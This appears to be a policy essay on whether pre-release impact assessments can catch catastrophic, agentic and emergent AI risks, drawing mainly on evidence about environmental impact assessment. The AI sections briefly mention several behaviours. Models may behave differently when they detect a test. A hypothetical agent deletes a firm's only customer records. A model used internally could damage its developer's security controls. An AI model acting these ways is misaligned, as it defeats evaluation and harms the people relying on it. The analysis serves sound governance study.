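# Can Impact Assessments Made Before Release Capture Catastrophic and Agentic AI Risks?

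## Impact assessment and what it would have to do for advanced AI

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of what a proposed project will do to people or the environment. Assessors write it before the project is approved and include measures to reduce the harm they expect. The oldest and most studied kind is environmental impact assessment (EIA), which governments use for roads, dams, mines and similar works. In a standard definition, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, describes EIA as the process of identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating the effects of a proposal "prior to major decisions being taken and commitments made" (*Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*, 1999).

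Governments and companies have since adapted the method to human rights and to automated systems. Advanced AI is harder to assess because some of the harms that worry researchers are unlikely but very severe, some would come from systems that act on their own, and some would appear only once many people use a system.

### One road, from proposal to follow-up

The A14 is a trunk road in eastern England that links the port of Felixstowe with the Midlands. In 2014 the Highways Agency, which then ran England's main roads, proposed to improve about 21 miles of it between Cambridge and Huntingdon. The plan included a new bypass south of Huntingdon and the demolition of a viaduct in the town.

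An assessment begins with screening, in which officials decide whether a proposal needs one and, if so, how detailed it must be. The A14 scheme counted as a nationally significant infrastructure project, and regulations required an EIA.

In scoping, assessors choose which impacts to examine. Nobody forecasts an impact that the scope leaves out, so mistakes at this step carry through to the end. The agency published its early results for comment in the Department for Transport's *A14 Cambridge to Huntingdon Improvement Scheme Preliminary Environmental Information Report* (2014). It has chapters on air and noise, heritage, landscape, wildlife, water, soil and waste, and local communities. Another chapter covers cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of the road and other developments nearby, such as the large housing scheme at Northstowe. Assessors also compare alternatives. Earlier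 studies of the A14 had looked at other routes and modes of transport and concluded that a new road scheme was necessary.

The next step is prediction. The A14 assessors used traffic figures from a model to estimate changes in noise and air pollution. Six areas along the route already breached air quality standards. The assessors expected cleaner air in three of them, because traffic would move to the bypass, and no significant change in the other three. They expected air along the bypass to get worse but stay within the standards.

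Mitigation is what the developer promises to do to avoid, reduce or offset the harm. On the A14, the builders put up noise barriers and, according to Highways Magazine, made 24 wildlife tunnels and planted 860,000 trees. Assessors then judge how significant the remaining effects are. English road assessors use a scale from large adverse through neutral to large beneficial. They rated the A14's effect on the water environment as slight adverse, and its effects on landscape and biodiversity as moderate adverse. These ratings allowed for mitigation, so the landscape rating depended on the trees growing.

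The public had ten weeks to comment on the preliminary report. The Secretary of State for Transport received the full environmental statement with the agency's application and was responsible for the decision. Construction started in November 2016, and the main part of the road opened in May 2020.

Follow-up is the checking that happens after approval. *Impact Assessment Follow-up* (Arts and Morrison-Saunders, 2022) divides it into monitoring, evaluation of the data, management action in response, communication with the people affected, and the governance that makes the rest possible. National Highways (2024), the government-owned company that now runs England's main road network, has its staff collect baseline data before construction and compare forecast effects with actual ones three years after opening.

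Evaluators visited the A14 in May 2023 and, in National Highways' *A14 Cambridge to Huntingdon improvement* (2024), judged noise and air quality to be in line with the forecast. Landscape, biodiversity, the historic environment and water were all worse than expected, and failed tree planting was a large part of the reason. Harris (2025), the company's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that the trees failed because of hot, dry weather, poor soil nutrients, inadequate aftercare and the use of bare-root trees, which are more likely to fail. He said the company does not normally test soil at the planning stage because planting can be five to eight years away and stockpiled soil degrades in that time. He also said that the Office of Rail and Road, the regulator, has no specific responsibility for checking whether the company complies with its consent order. The company has since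 replanted. The original landscape forecast depended on planting that was still years away, and only a later visit showed that it had failed.

### Where the method came from

EIA began with the US *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA). Congress requires every federal agency to write a "detailed statement" on any major action that would significantly affect the human environment. In the text as amended to July 2025, the statement must cover the action's reasonably foreseeable effects, the harms the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives (including no action), and any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

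Under NEPA, an agency that foresees a significant effect writes an environmental impact statement, normally within two years and 150 pages. If it foresees none, or does not know, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, unless the action falls into a class that the law or an agency has exempted. When deciding which document to write, the agency need not commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. This rule is sensible for a railway or a ski resort but less suitable for a new technology about which little data exists.

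NEPA requires agencies to follow a procedure but does not dictate their decisions. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the Forest Service had to prepare an impact statement before deciding whether to permit a ski resort in a national forest. In May 2025, in a dispute over an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Court described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). An agency may give environmental harm whatever weight it reasonably sees fit under its governing statute and other environmental laws. It can therefore lawfully approve a project after publishing a forecast of serious damage.

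The Utah case also limited which effects an agency must assess. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices held 8–0 that the railway's regulator did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate from the line in time or place.

Other countries quickly copied the American model, with Australia, Canada, Sweden and New Zealand among the early adopters. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, counted more than 100 countries that practised environmental impact assessment (EIA). Morgan (2012), in *Environmental impact assessment*, searched a database of environmental law and found that 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations had either passed legislation or signed an international agreement that mentions EIA. Lenders that participate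 in the Equator Principles, launched in 2003, also require an impact assessment for major projects above a funding threshold. Morgan finds it ironic that countries widely adopted the impact statement but tended to overlook the environmental policy it was supposed to enforce.

### Human rights and algorithmic versions

The method also split into specialised forms, often because people were dissatisfied with what EIA left out. A human rights impact assessment examines how a company's activity affects people's internationally recognised rights, such as privacy, health or free expression. A company might commission one before it opens a mine, or before it offers a messaging service in a country where the police demand users' data. The assessors start with the people the activity may harm and usually try to interview them or their representatives. Often no public official's decision depends on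 the result, and the company itself decides how to respond.

An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire or report on the likely effects of an automated or AI system, usually completed by the organisation that will use the system. Canada's federal government, for example, has its departments fill in a questionnaire before they automate decisions about people. Typical questions cover what the system decides, whose data it uses and how a person can challenge the result. The format suits a system with one known job, such as sorting visa applications. The organisation using the system knows that job well but may know little about how the developer built the underlying model.

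### Why advanced AI is a hard case

The A14 assessors could predict traffic noise because engineers had measured it on many other roads. Some harms people fear from AI have no earlier case to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

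Scoping is difficult because general-purpose AI, as Bengio and colleagues define it, can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, whereas a bypass has one use. One model may draft letters for a school, write software for a bank and help a criminal compose scam messages. The developer cannot list every use in advance, and the customers, who know how they will use the model, did not build it. Most of a model's effects come from what other people do with it, so a scope as narrow as the one the Supreme Court allowed for the Utah railway could leave out nearly all of them.

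AI agents add a further difficulty. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Nobody can give assessors a complete plan of an agent's actions, the way engineers can give them drawings of a road, because the agent works out its steps as it goes, based on the files, websites and error messages it comes across.

The system in use may also differ from the one assessors examined. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power to produce an answer. Developers can do more of this after release, and customers can connect the model to new tools. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real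 use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

Finally, EIA presupposes a clear moment of decision. A bypass, for example, carries no traffic until the government has approved it. An AI developer, however, can use a new model inside the company to write code or run experiments well before the public gets access. Some risks begin with this internal deployment. A model that can edit the company's software could damage its security controls during this period, so an assessment finished just before public release would come too late. Some developers now publish risk reports, which are written arguments about how much catastrophic risk their models pose and why.

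### Catastrophic, agentic and emergent risk

A catastrophic risk is a possible harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that may be unlikely in any given year. Suppose a chatbot gives a novice instructions good enough to make a dangerous pathogen. The harm could be enormous, but a person carries out every step, and a tester could in principle find the problem by questioning that one model.

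An agentic risk is a possible harm from the actions an AI agent chooses while pursuing its goal. For example, a small firm tells an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records. The loss is serious for the firm but has little effect on the rest of the world. A single agent can cause it, and a realistic trial run might have revealed the problem.

An emergent risk cannot be found by examining each part alone. It appears at greater scale, in use, or when systems interact. Suppose an employer scores job applications with a program that wrongly marks down people with career gaps. A rejected applicant can try elsewhere. But if every large employer in the region buys the same program, they all reject the same people, and no single employer's assessment would have shown this. The risk is not agentic, because the program only produces scores, and it is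 far from catastrophic.

One risk can also have all three properties. If thousands of agents managed electricity demand and reacted to one another's decisions, they might cause a blackout across a continent that no test of a single agent would have predicted. The distinctions matter because each property makes a different part of an assessment harder. It is hard to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe or describe an agent's actions in advance, and emergent effects tend to fall outside the assessment's scope.

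### Three tests, and the evidence for them

Three tests determine whether an impact assessment has done its job. The test of foresight is whether the assessors identified the harm before the decision and judged its likelihood and severity reasonably well. The test of influence is whether the people in charge decided differently because of the assessment, for example by cancelling the project, redesigning it or attaching conditions. The test of follow-up is whether anyone checked afterwards what had happened and whether the safeguards worked. An assessment can pass one test and fail another, as when a minister ignores an accurate forecast or a monitoring programme records harm that nobody foresaw.

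Influence is the hardest to establish. Cashmore and colleagues distinguish procedural effectiveness, meaning whether assessors followed the expected steps, from substantive effectiveness, meaning whether the assessment achieved its purpose. Researchers have mostly studied procedure because it is easier to observe. Cashmore and colleagues argue that influence cannot be measured objectively, and people who work with assessments may overstate it when an interviewer asks about it in general terms. Researchers can also underestimate influence, because a strict system may deter developers from proposing their worst projects, and projects that are never proposed leave no records to count.

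Other kinds of evidence have their own blind spots.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Whether decision-makers believe that an assessment changed their decision | What they would have decided without it |
| Audits of past predictions | Whether measured effects matched the forecast | Whether the estimate for a very rare disaster was right, since years without one are likely either way |
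| Legal and case histories | What officials knew, wrote and decided in a particular dispute or disaster | How typical the case is |
| Trials of AI questionnaires | Whether people complete them consistently and notice more possible harms | Whether fewer people come to harm |
| Theory | What no assessor could achieve under stated assumptions | Whether real systems fit the assumptions |
| Experiments | Whether a model's behaviour in a test carries over to another setting | How often the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
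| Incidents | That a harm is possible, and whether an earlier assessment had covered it | How common the harm is, since many incidents go unreported |
| Developers' risk reports and outside reviews | How a developer reasons about risk, and where reviewers disagree | What the developer has withheld or failed to notice |

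## Surveys and interviews on whether assessments change decisions

Since about 1990, researchers have asked planners, officials, developers and the consultants who write impact statements, mostly in Europe, whether assessments change decisions. Most respondents credit assessments with some influence, but their answers are much less favourable when researchers ask about particular results. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment: Challenges and Opportunities*, had already concluded that assessments had "far less influence than their original supporters had hoped".

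### Broad questions and specific ones

Sadler (1996), in *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World*, reported an international survey of people who work with assessments. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency and the IAIA ran the project. They sent the questionnaire to IAIA members with a newsletter in October 1994, and professional networks in Europe, Australia and New Zealand passed it on. Over about a year, 324 people replied. Only about 15% of IAIA members responded, perhaps because the form took more than 40 minutes to complete in trials. Most of the respondents' experience was in North America, Western Europe and Australia.

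In one question, respondents rated how much assessments influence decisions by ensuring that environmental considerations are fully taken into account. Of the respondents, 23% rated them very influential and 46% moderately influential. The often quoted figure of 69% combines these two groups. In a separate question, respondents said how often assessments achieve particular results.

| Result of assessment (Sadler) | Always | Often | Sometimes | Seldom or never |
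|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes to more informed decisions | 28% | 42% | 27% | 3% |
| Prevents damage beyond what would be achieved without it | 16% | 38% | 38% | 7% |
| Keeps impacts as low as reasonably practical | 5% | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Puts development on a sustainable basis | 4% | 15% | 39% | 40% |
| Avoids irreversible changes | 3% | 15% | 50% | 29% |

Comparing 69% with 3% is slightly unfair, because the first figure combines the top two of four answers and the second counts only the top one of five. The gap is still very large on the table's common scale, where 70% of respondents thought assessments always or often made decisions better informed and 18% thought they always or often avoided irreversible changes. Sadler describes the results as an "ascending staircase" in which each step is harder to deliver than the last.

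In *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, Wood and Jones (1997) studied 40 decisions by UK councils, reading the documents and interviewing planners, developers and consultants. Planning officers, the council staff who recommend whether to approve a project, said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation in 35% of cases and some or moderate influence in another 26%.

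Wood and Jones also asked the officers what would have happened without an assessment. According to Cashmore and colleagues, who reviewed this and a dozen similar studies, only one officer (3%) thought the decision would have been reversed, while 47% thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision at all. The other 50% thought the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, such as by supplying information for the conditions attached to approval.

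If the 40 cases were a random sample, one reversal would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 13%. A low rate would also be expected if most proposals were acceptable to begin with. And a simple count gives a cancelled car park the same weight as a cancelled chemical works, although stopping one very harmful project could justify many assessments that changed nothing.

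In the Netherlands, ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997) collected more than 600 telephone responses from people involved in 100 projects. They found a clear direct impact in 79% of cases, a broad category that included effects on people's opinions (68%) as well as on the project's design (52%). They then compared the value each assessment added with the money and time spent on it. On this stricter measure, 14% of assessments had a large net benefit, 26% a reasonable one, 30% a small one, and 30% none.

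*Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*, a review of 40 cases by Jones, Wood and Dipper, shows the same pattern. It found mixed performance, yet the "overwhelming response" was that assessment had been of benefit. People can sincerely find a process useful even when it has not changed what gets built.

### Why irreversible change is the closest figure to catastrophic risk

None of these surveys asked about catastrophes. The nearest substitute is Sadler's question on irreversible changes, because a catastrophe can't be undone either. If a bypass turns out noisier than expected, the road authority can add barriers, and if trees die it can replant them. No similar remedy exists after mass deaths, or after a developer has released a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. Later monitoring can't repair such a harm even if it reveals it, so the assessment has to work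 before approval.

A method that often succeeds may be good enough for ordinary harms such as noise or dust, but a single catastrophic failure can outweigh all the successes. The share of respondents who chose "always" is therefore more relevant for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. Half of Sadler's respondents chose "sometimes".

The comparison is limited because respondents were probably thinking of losses such as a flooded valley or cleared woodland, which are near certain once construction begins. Officials may foresee such a loss and accept it because they want the dam. They would be much less likely to accept mass deaths knowingly, so the survey may be too pessimistic in that respect. But a catastrophe with a small yearly probability is harder to foresee than a flooded valley and gives officials less to react to, so the survey may also be too optimistic.

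In Sadler's survey, 55% of respondents also thought assessments were very or moderately influential in ensuring that risks are fully taken into account. Only 22% said the same about arrangements for managing unanticipated impacts, the item closest to emergent risk, and 27% thought assessments had no influence on those arrangements. Three-quarters thought assessments had little or no success in indicating how much confidence to place in the data behind a prediction. Officials deciding about an unlikely disaster especially need this information, because a low estimate based on good data and a low estimate based on guesswork call for different decisions.

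### Why many assessments change little

One explanation is that by the time assessors start work, a developer has often bought the land, chosen the site and paid for much of the design. Respondents to Sadler's survey split evenly, 48% to 48%, on whether assessments had much influence on where projects go. Cashmore and colleagues add that many procedures treat the assessment as an audit of a finished design, although the design keeps changing. Frost (1997), a British study in their review, found that in half of its cases the design changed after the report was published. Such changes can make the promised safeguards obsolete before construction begins.

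In most countries, an assessment's main product is a stand-alone report, which officials receive alongside the economic case and letters from objectors. Cashmore and colleagues hypothesize that this passive role is a main reason assessments have a limited effect on decisions. Gwilliam's (2002) survey of 58 planning officers in England and Wales is consistent with this. The officers found the report too long in 44% of cases, and those who did not read more of it mainly blamed a lack of time or technical expertise. Many were also wary of the findings because the developer had paid for them. While 67% said that assessments ought to have a large influence, 28% said that they did in practice.

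In Hong Kong in the mid-1990s, the director of environmental protection had to refer a case to a more senior official if an assessment showed that a project would cause serious harm, or that the developer would not pay to prevent it. Unresolved disputes went to the Chief Secretary. In an account that Sadler reprints, Hong Kong's environment department credited this procedure with significant redesigns of several major projects. The department was describing its own system, but the mechanism is plausible because the procedure required someone with authority to respond to a bad finding.

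When assessments alter a project, they usually adjust its details. British studies found design changes in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. In Kobus and Lee (1993), 47% of projects had minor changes and 11% had major ones. Cashmore and colleagues call this "fine tuning", as when a developer moves an access road or adds a noise barrier but keeps the site. Refusal is rarer. When the Netherlands Commission for EIA surveyed 14 jurisdictions in 1996, six reported no rejections and the other eight reported rejecting between 1% and 20% of projects. Fine-tuning works well for harms that shrink in proportion to the effort spent on them, but is less useful when the only adequate response is to delay or abandon the project.

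At the extreme, an assessment is a box-ticking exercise that satisfies a requirement but has no effect on the decision. A developer may see it as a hurdle to getting a permit, and officials may file it after checking only that every chapter is present. *EIA's contribution to environmental decision-making on large chemical plants* describes a Dutch case close to this, in which the contents of the assessment contributed little to the decisions on environmental permits.

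The 47% in Wood and Jones does not measure box-ticking, because an officer may study an assessment closely, find nothing alarming and approve a project that deserved approval. That assessment did not change the decision, but it could have. To distinguish such cases from box-ticking, a researcher would have to check whether officials reacted to proposals with serious problems, and a sample of 40 is likely to contain few of those.

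### Effects that a count of changed decisions misses

Defenders of assessment argue that much of its influence occurs outside the approval decision. Their most important claim is that a developer who expects public scrutiny may drop the worst site before submitting anything. Cashmore and colleagues cite some evidence that this happens. If this deterrent effect is strong, the proposals that reach officials are already the better ones, and a low reversal rate is partly a sign of success.

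Lovo (2014) tested a related idea using data on firm registrations rather than people's opinions. In 2006 India moved the assessment of some polluting activities from the central government to the states, and kept it centralised for others. Lovo compared the number of registered firms founded between 1998 and 2012 in states that enforced environmental rules strictly and in states that did not. Lovo found that, after the reform, strict enforcement reduced the number of new firms in the industries that the states now assessed, but not in the other industries. If strict states had simply become worse places to do business, the number of new firms should have fallen in both groups of industries.

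This is much better evidence of cause than a questionnaire can provide. But it compares strict with lax enforcement, so it does not show what would happen with no assessment at all. Some entrepreneurs may have opened in a laxer state instead. The number of firms is also weak evidence of whether the missing ones would have been the worst polluters or just the ones least able to afford the paperwork. An AI model built in one country can cause harm in another, so driving a project across a border would offer little protection.

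Assessments can also influence a second part of the decision, the conditions that officials attach to an approval, such as limits on working hours or a duty to monitor water. In Sadler's survey, 72% of respondents thought assessments were very or moderately influential in setting these conditions, compared with 69% for environmental considerations generally. Wood and Jones list help with conditions among the main benefits of assessments, after better information. But conditions only protect people if developers obey them. Tinker et al. (2005) point out that the safeguards in an environmental statement are often non-binding proposals, which officials have to turn into enforceable conditions and then monitor. Half of Sadler's respondents rated surveillance of approval conditions as poor or very poor, and 56% said the same of monitoring. Assessments therefore seem to have the most influence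 on conditions, which authorities then check poorly.

Finally, assessments may change institutions slowly. Agencies hire ecologists, who argue with the engineers, and outside groups use the published reports to hold the agency to account. Of Sadler's respondents, 89% saw a significant or moderate rise in awareness of environmental and social concerns. In the Dutch study, 65% of assessments had some indirect effect, meaning they affected something other than the process they were written for, such as an organisation's skills or values. Cashmore and colleagues think this slow influence is larger than most people assume, but concede that it would be extremely difficult to prove. They count 280 consultancies with expertise in assessment and 63 courses in Britain, which is evidence that a profession has grown up but not that the environment is better protected. This kind of learning also depends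 on a long run of similar projects and on mistakes that the institution survives.

### How far to trust the answers

A small Dutch study shows how much the choice of method can affect whether assessments appear effective. In 1994 two ministries examined the same ten assessments in three ways. Two appeared to have been effective when researchers relied on project documents and similar records, four when they also reconstructed how each case had unfolded, and six when they used the opinions of the people involved. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and documents can miss a conversation that changed somebody's mind.

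Wood and Jones noticed a similar mismatch. Officers said that an assessment had more than marginal influence, but the decision-makers' summary reports on those projects did not reflect that influence. An official who has read a long report, or paid a colleague to read it, may be reluctant to call it useless. Planners may also be biased in the other direction, because they may prefer to think that professional judgement would have reached the right answer without the assessment.

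The answers also depend on who is asked. For a 1996 study by the UK Department of the Environment, researchers interviewed 15 planning officers and 22 consultees, the outside bodies that comment on applications. Four in five officers thought that assessment had much or some influence on the decision, compared with 37% of consultees. Another 36% of consultees did not know. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found that people in Brazil disagreed even on the standard to apply. Businesses and economic officials judged assessments by how much time and money they took, while activists judged them by whether they protected the environment. Both groups called assessments ineffective, but for unrelated reasons, so an average of such answers would be hard to interpret.

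Many respondents also have a professional stake. About half of Sadler's replies came from members of the IAIA, whose work depends on governments continuing to require assessments. The head of the Canadian agency that led the study wrote in its foreword that the answer to whether assessment leads to better decisions was "a clear yes". Sadler argues that specialists tend to be self-critical, and the low marks they gave for monitoring support this. But specialists can criticise how assessments are done while assuming that better ones would work. Cashmore and colleagues quote Emmelin (1998), who asked what else an emerging profession would be expected to say when it reached its usual conclusion that its methods do good and need more resources.

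The most serious weakness is still the missing comparison, since officers can only imagine what they would have decided without an assessment. After years in a system where assessments are normal, they may also have absorbed concerns that the system introduced. Better sampling or a higher response rate would not solve this. The 3% figure in Wood and Jones therefore reflects what officers believed and is a poor estimate of how many projects assessments stopped.

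### Later attempts to find a comparison

Later research has only partly closed the gap. Caro-Gonzalez, Nita and colleagues (2023), in *From procedural to transformative*, reviewed 280 publications from 1997 to 2021 and found that researchers still gave significant weight to procedure when judging effectiveness, despite growing interest in other measures. *The effectiveness of EIA as an instrument*, a review of Dutch and British experience about 25 years after the European Union first required assessments, also noted that researchers had rarely investigated whether assessments bring environmental values into decisions. Researchers still use surveys. Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders*, modelled theirs on earlier ones in the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark, which makes countries easier to compare but does not solve the problem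 of self-report.

Case studies can examine the sequence of events more closely. Nordregio, a Nordic research institute, studied the role of assessment in five large development projects, four of them planned under great political pressure and public debate. In three of the five, assessment seems to have had limited influence on planning and decisions. Two of the projects caused substantial environmental damage once built, and two never started. Projects can collapse for lack of money or political support, so abandonment is not by itself evidence that an assessment worked.

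*Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* (2026) attempts a more deliberate comparison. It covers six disputed US infrastructure and resource projects between 1962 and 2025 where the combined effects on a whole region or ecosystem were much larger than the project's direct effects. The study examines whether the government would have approved each project if it had considered only the direct effects. It compares each project with similar ones that were approved, and traces the reasoning through impact statements, official decisions and court opinions.

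In all six cases, the direct effects resembled those of projects the government had authorised. In five, analysis of wider effects, such as contamination across a watershed and the further development the project would attract, provided the grounds for refusing, cancelling or substantially restricting the project. In the sixth, nobody analysed the wider effects, and the damage to the river basin later required extremely costly restoration.

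This is the most encouraging evidence that assessments can catch emergent risks, because the decisive harm in these cases did not come from the project alone. It also suggests that asking officials about average projects may understate what assessments can do in the most important cases. But six hand-picked disputes cannot show how often this happens. Large controversies attract lawyers, scientists and organised opponents, any of whom might have stopped the project by other means. The evidence linking analysis to outcome also varied, from explicit legal citations to inference. The study describes the analysis as necessary in such cases but not sufficient.

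Agencies also tend to assess cumulative effects badly. Two-thirds of Sadler's respondents rated this part of assessments as poor or very poor. Nearly thirty years later, *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (2025) reported that such analyses have historically not been robust, especially for decisions about a single site. The Supreme Court's ruling on the Utah railway that year also gave US agencies more freedom to leave out the effects of separate projects.

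## Audits that compare predicted impacts with actual ones

In a post-audit, a researcher returns to a project years after its impact statement was written and compares the predictions with what happened. Unlike surveys, which record what people believe about assessments, post-audits test foresight directly, but they cannot show whether a forecast changed anyone's decision.

### How auditors score a forecast

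The auditor first lists every prediction in the impact statement. A good prediction might be that daytime noise at the nearest house will rise by no more than three decibels in the year after a road opens. The auditor then looks for measurements from before construction as well as after, because the rise can't be calculated without a baseline. If the rise was 3.5 decibels, a strict auditor marks the prediction wrong and a lenient one marks it nearly accurate. If the assessors wrote only that people in some houses may notice a change in noise, the auditor can't score the prediction because almost any result would fit it.

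Oxford Brookes University's *Hinkley Point C Peak Construction* (2024), commissioned by a group of local authorities, is an audit of a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. Researchers listed the predicted impacts, collected published monitoring data and rated each topic on a five-colour scale from very accurate to very inaccurate, with a sixth colour for topics with no information.

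The developer first forecast a peak of 5,600 workers on site. After a review between 2019 and 2022 it raised the figure to 8,600, and in 2024 it was preparing a plan likely to take the peak above 12,000, more than double the first forecast. The revised forecast was wrong because it underestimated how far the civil engineering work would overlap with the mechanical and electrical work. But predictions about local hiring, training and apprenticeships proved accurate, so the researchers gave the economic topic two colours, one for very accurate predictions and one for inaccuracies in many areas. They could not complete the audit for pollution and wildlife because the detailed data were not public, and wrote that "it must be assumed" that these impacts were well regulated.

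Predictions are also hard to score when they lead developers to prevent the harm, because an audit that checks only whether the harm occurred would count them as false alarms. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, recorded 340 predictions from six projects in Western Australia. For 150 of them, no matching impact occurred, and in about a third of those cases the developer had taken some action that prevented it. At a mineral sands plant, for instance, the pollution controls on the first stage performed unexpectedly badly and the plant smelled. When the owners proposed to double its capacity, the assessment led them to fit better equipment on both stages, and afterwards neighbours complained only occasionally.

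### Two accuracy rates from one British audit

After asking British planning officers about 40 decisions, Wood and Jones worked with Dipper to check forecasts against what had happened. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects with planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents.

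| Outcome | Predictions | Share of all 865 | Share of the 488 auditable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44.3% | 78.5% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12.1% | 21.5% |
| Not auditable | 377 | 43.6% | – |

The study reports a success rate of 79%, which is the share of auditable predictions that were accurate or nearly so. A reader could also divide the same 383 successes by all 865 predictions and get 44%, which is the chance that a prediction picked at random from the 28 statements could be both checked and confirmed.

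The 44% is too low as a measure of skill because it treats the 377 predictions that lacked data to check them as wrong. If all of them had come true, the overall rate would have been 88%. The 79% is too high unless the unchecked predictions were as accurate as the checked ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they were. *Auditing the Socio-economic Impacts of a Major Construction Project* (Chadwick and Glasson, 1999) points out that testable predictions often concern minor impacts, while assessors describe the major ones only in general terms. The most important predictions may therefore be the most likely to go unchecked.

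Auditors could not score the 377 predictions mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the outcome depended on time. More monitoring would have let them score some of these, but not the predictions that were too vague to have a definite meaning. Vague predictions are also of little use to officials before construction starts, because they don't indicate how much harm to plan for.

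Preliminary results from eight UK projects are similar. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, counted 366 predictions, 78% of which were qualitative (they gave no number). Auditors could check 57% of the 366, and nearly three-quarters of those were accurate, or a little over 40% of the total. These results are weak independent confirmation because Dipper also worked on the larger study and the projects may overlap.

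### Why other audits give different figures

In the 1980s, American researchers checked 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 US impact statements. They found relatively few inaccurate forecasts, but only 30% of the impacts were close to the forecast without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. A lenient auditor could combine the two groups and report that nearly 60% of the forecasts were accurate.

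Buckley's (1991) Australian audit appears much more damning. *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2000) reports that Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found that predictions were less than 50% accurate on average, and occasionally wrong by a factor of more than 100. The article compares this unfavourably with flipping a coin, which is misleading because average accuracy here appears to measure how close each predicted number came to the real one. If assessors predict 100 tonnes of dust and the site produces 200, the forecast scores 50%, but it could still be far better than a guess. In an earlier report, Buckley classed 28% of the auditable predictions as completely inaccurate, not far from the 21% that Wood and colleagues judged inaccurate in Britain.

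Chadwick and Glasson audited the predictions made for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The developer paid for monitoring throughout the eight-year construction, so the auditors could check a very high proportion of the testable predictions about jobs, traffic and other social and economic effects. For 60% of these, the actual impact fell within the predicted range or within 20% of the predicted value, while one in seven predictions was wrong by more than 50%. The predictions were not consistently too high or too low.

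| Audit | Sample | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 865 predictions, 28 UK projects | Accurate or nearly accurate | 79% of auditable predictions, 44% of all |
| US audit of the 1980s | 239 forecasts, 29 statements | Close to the forecast without qualification | 30% |
| Buckley, as relayed by Canadian Consulting Engineer | 181 Australian statements | No pass mark; average accuracy | Below 50% |
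| Chadwick and Glasson | One UK power station | Within the range, or within 20% | 60% of audited predictions |
| Morrison-Saunders | 75 impacts, six Australian projects | Impact matched a prediction | 57% of impacts |

The scoring rule alone can produce differences as large as these. Suppose assessors forecast 100 lorries a day and 125 arrive. The forecast fails the Sizewell test because it is out by 25%. It might pass as "nearly accurate" in a study that relies on the auditor's judgement. It scores 80% if accuracy means the smaller number divided by the larger. The studies also covered different kinds of projects and effects, so the range from 30% to 79% is poor evidence that British assessors forecast better than American ones.

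### Harms that nobody predicted

For advanced AI, the number of harms that assessors missed entirely may matter more than any accuracy rate. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects, and the American researchers also found very few. The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand, a professional body, also concludes in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely miss an impact, though they often overestimate or underestimate it.

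Morrison-Saunders started from the impacts that occurred and found a higher rate of surprises. Of 75 impacts, assessors had predicted 57% accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the other 14% were unexpected. That amounts to about ten surprises in six projects, compared with six in 28 projects. The Australian projects may have been more unusual, or their monitoring more thorough. Auditors who rely on site visits and interviews can find only what is visible or what somebody remembers, so a low count of surprises partly reflects how hard people looked.

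Starting from the impacts also shows how much managers can do after a forecast fails. In the Australian projects, managers responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response. Assessors had predicted 18 of those 28 inaccurately or not at all. One project was a small dam on a brook where lampreys swim upstream to spawn. The assessors expected the fish to get past the dam overland, through vegetation that the builders would maintain beside it. When the managers saw that this was not working, they smoothed the wall's sharp corners, filled its cracks and put up mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that the changes had worked. Morrison-Saunders reasonably counts this as a success for the assessment, since it had alerted people to the lampreys, but the managers also had time to watch the first attempt fail and try again.

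### How often anyone checks

Dipper reviewed the published audits and concluded that they were not widespread. Frost separately analysed 700 British environmental statements and found that only 30% proposed any monitoring, which British rules at the time did not require. Canada's environment commissioner reported in 1998 that authorities had not planned follow-up for a third of 48 projects that required it. Dutch law obliged authorities to evaluate projects afterwards, but they often did not. These figures are old, and England's road authority now compares forecasts with results routinely, as it did on the A14. But auditors still run into the same problem at Hinkley Point C, one of Europe's largest construction sites, where environmental data are missing.

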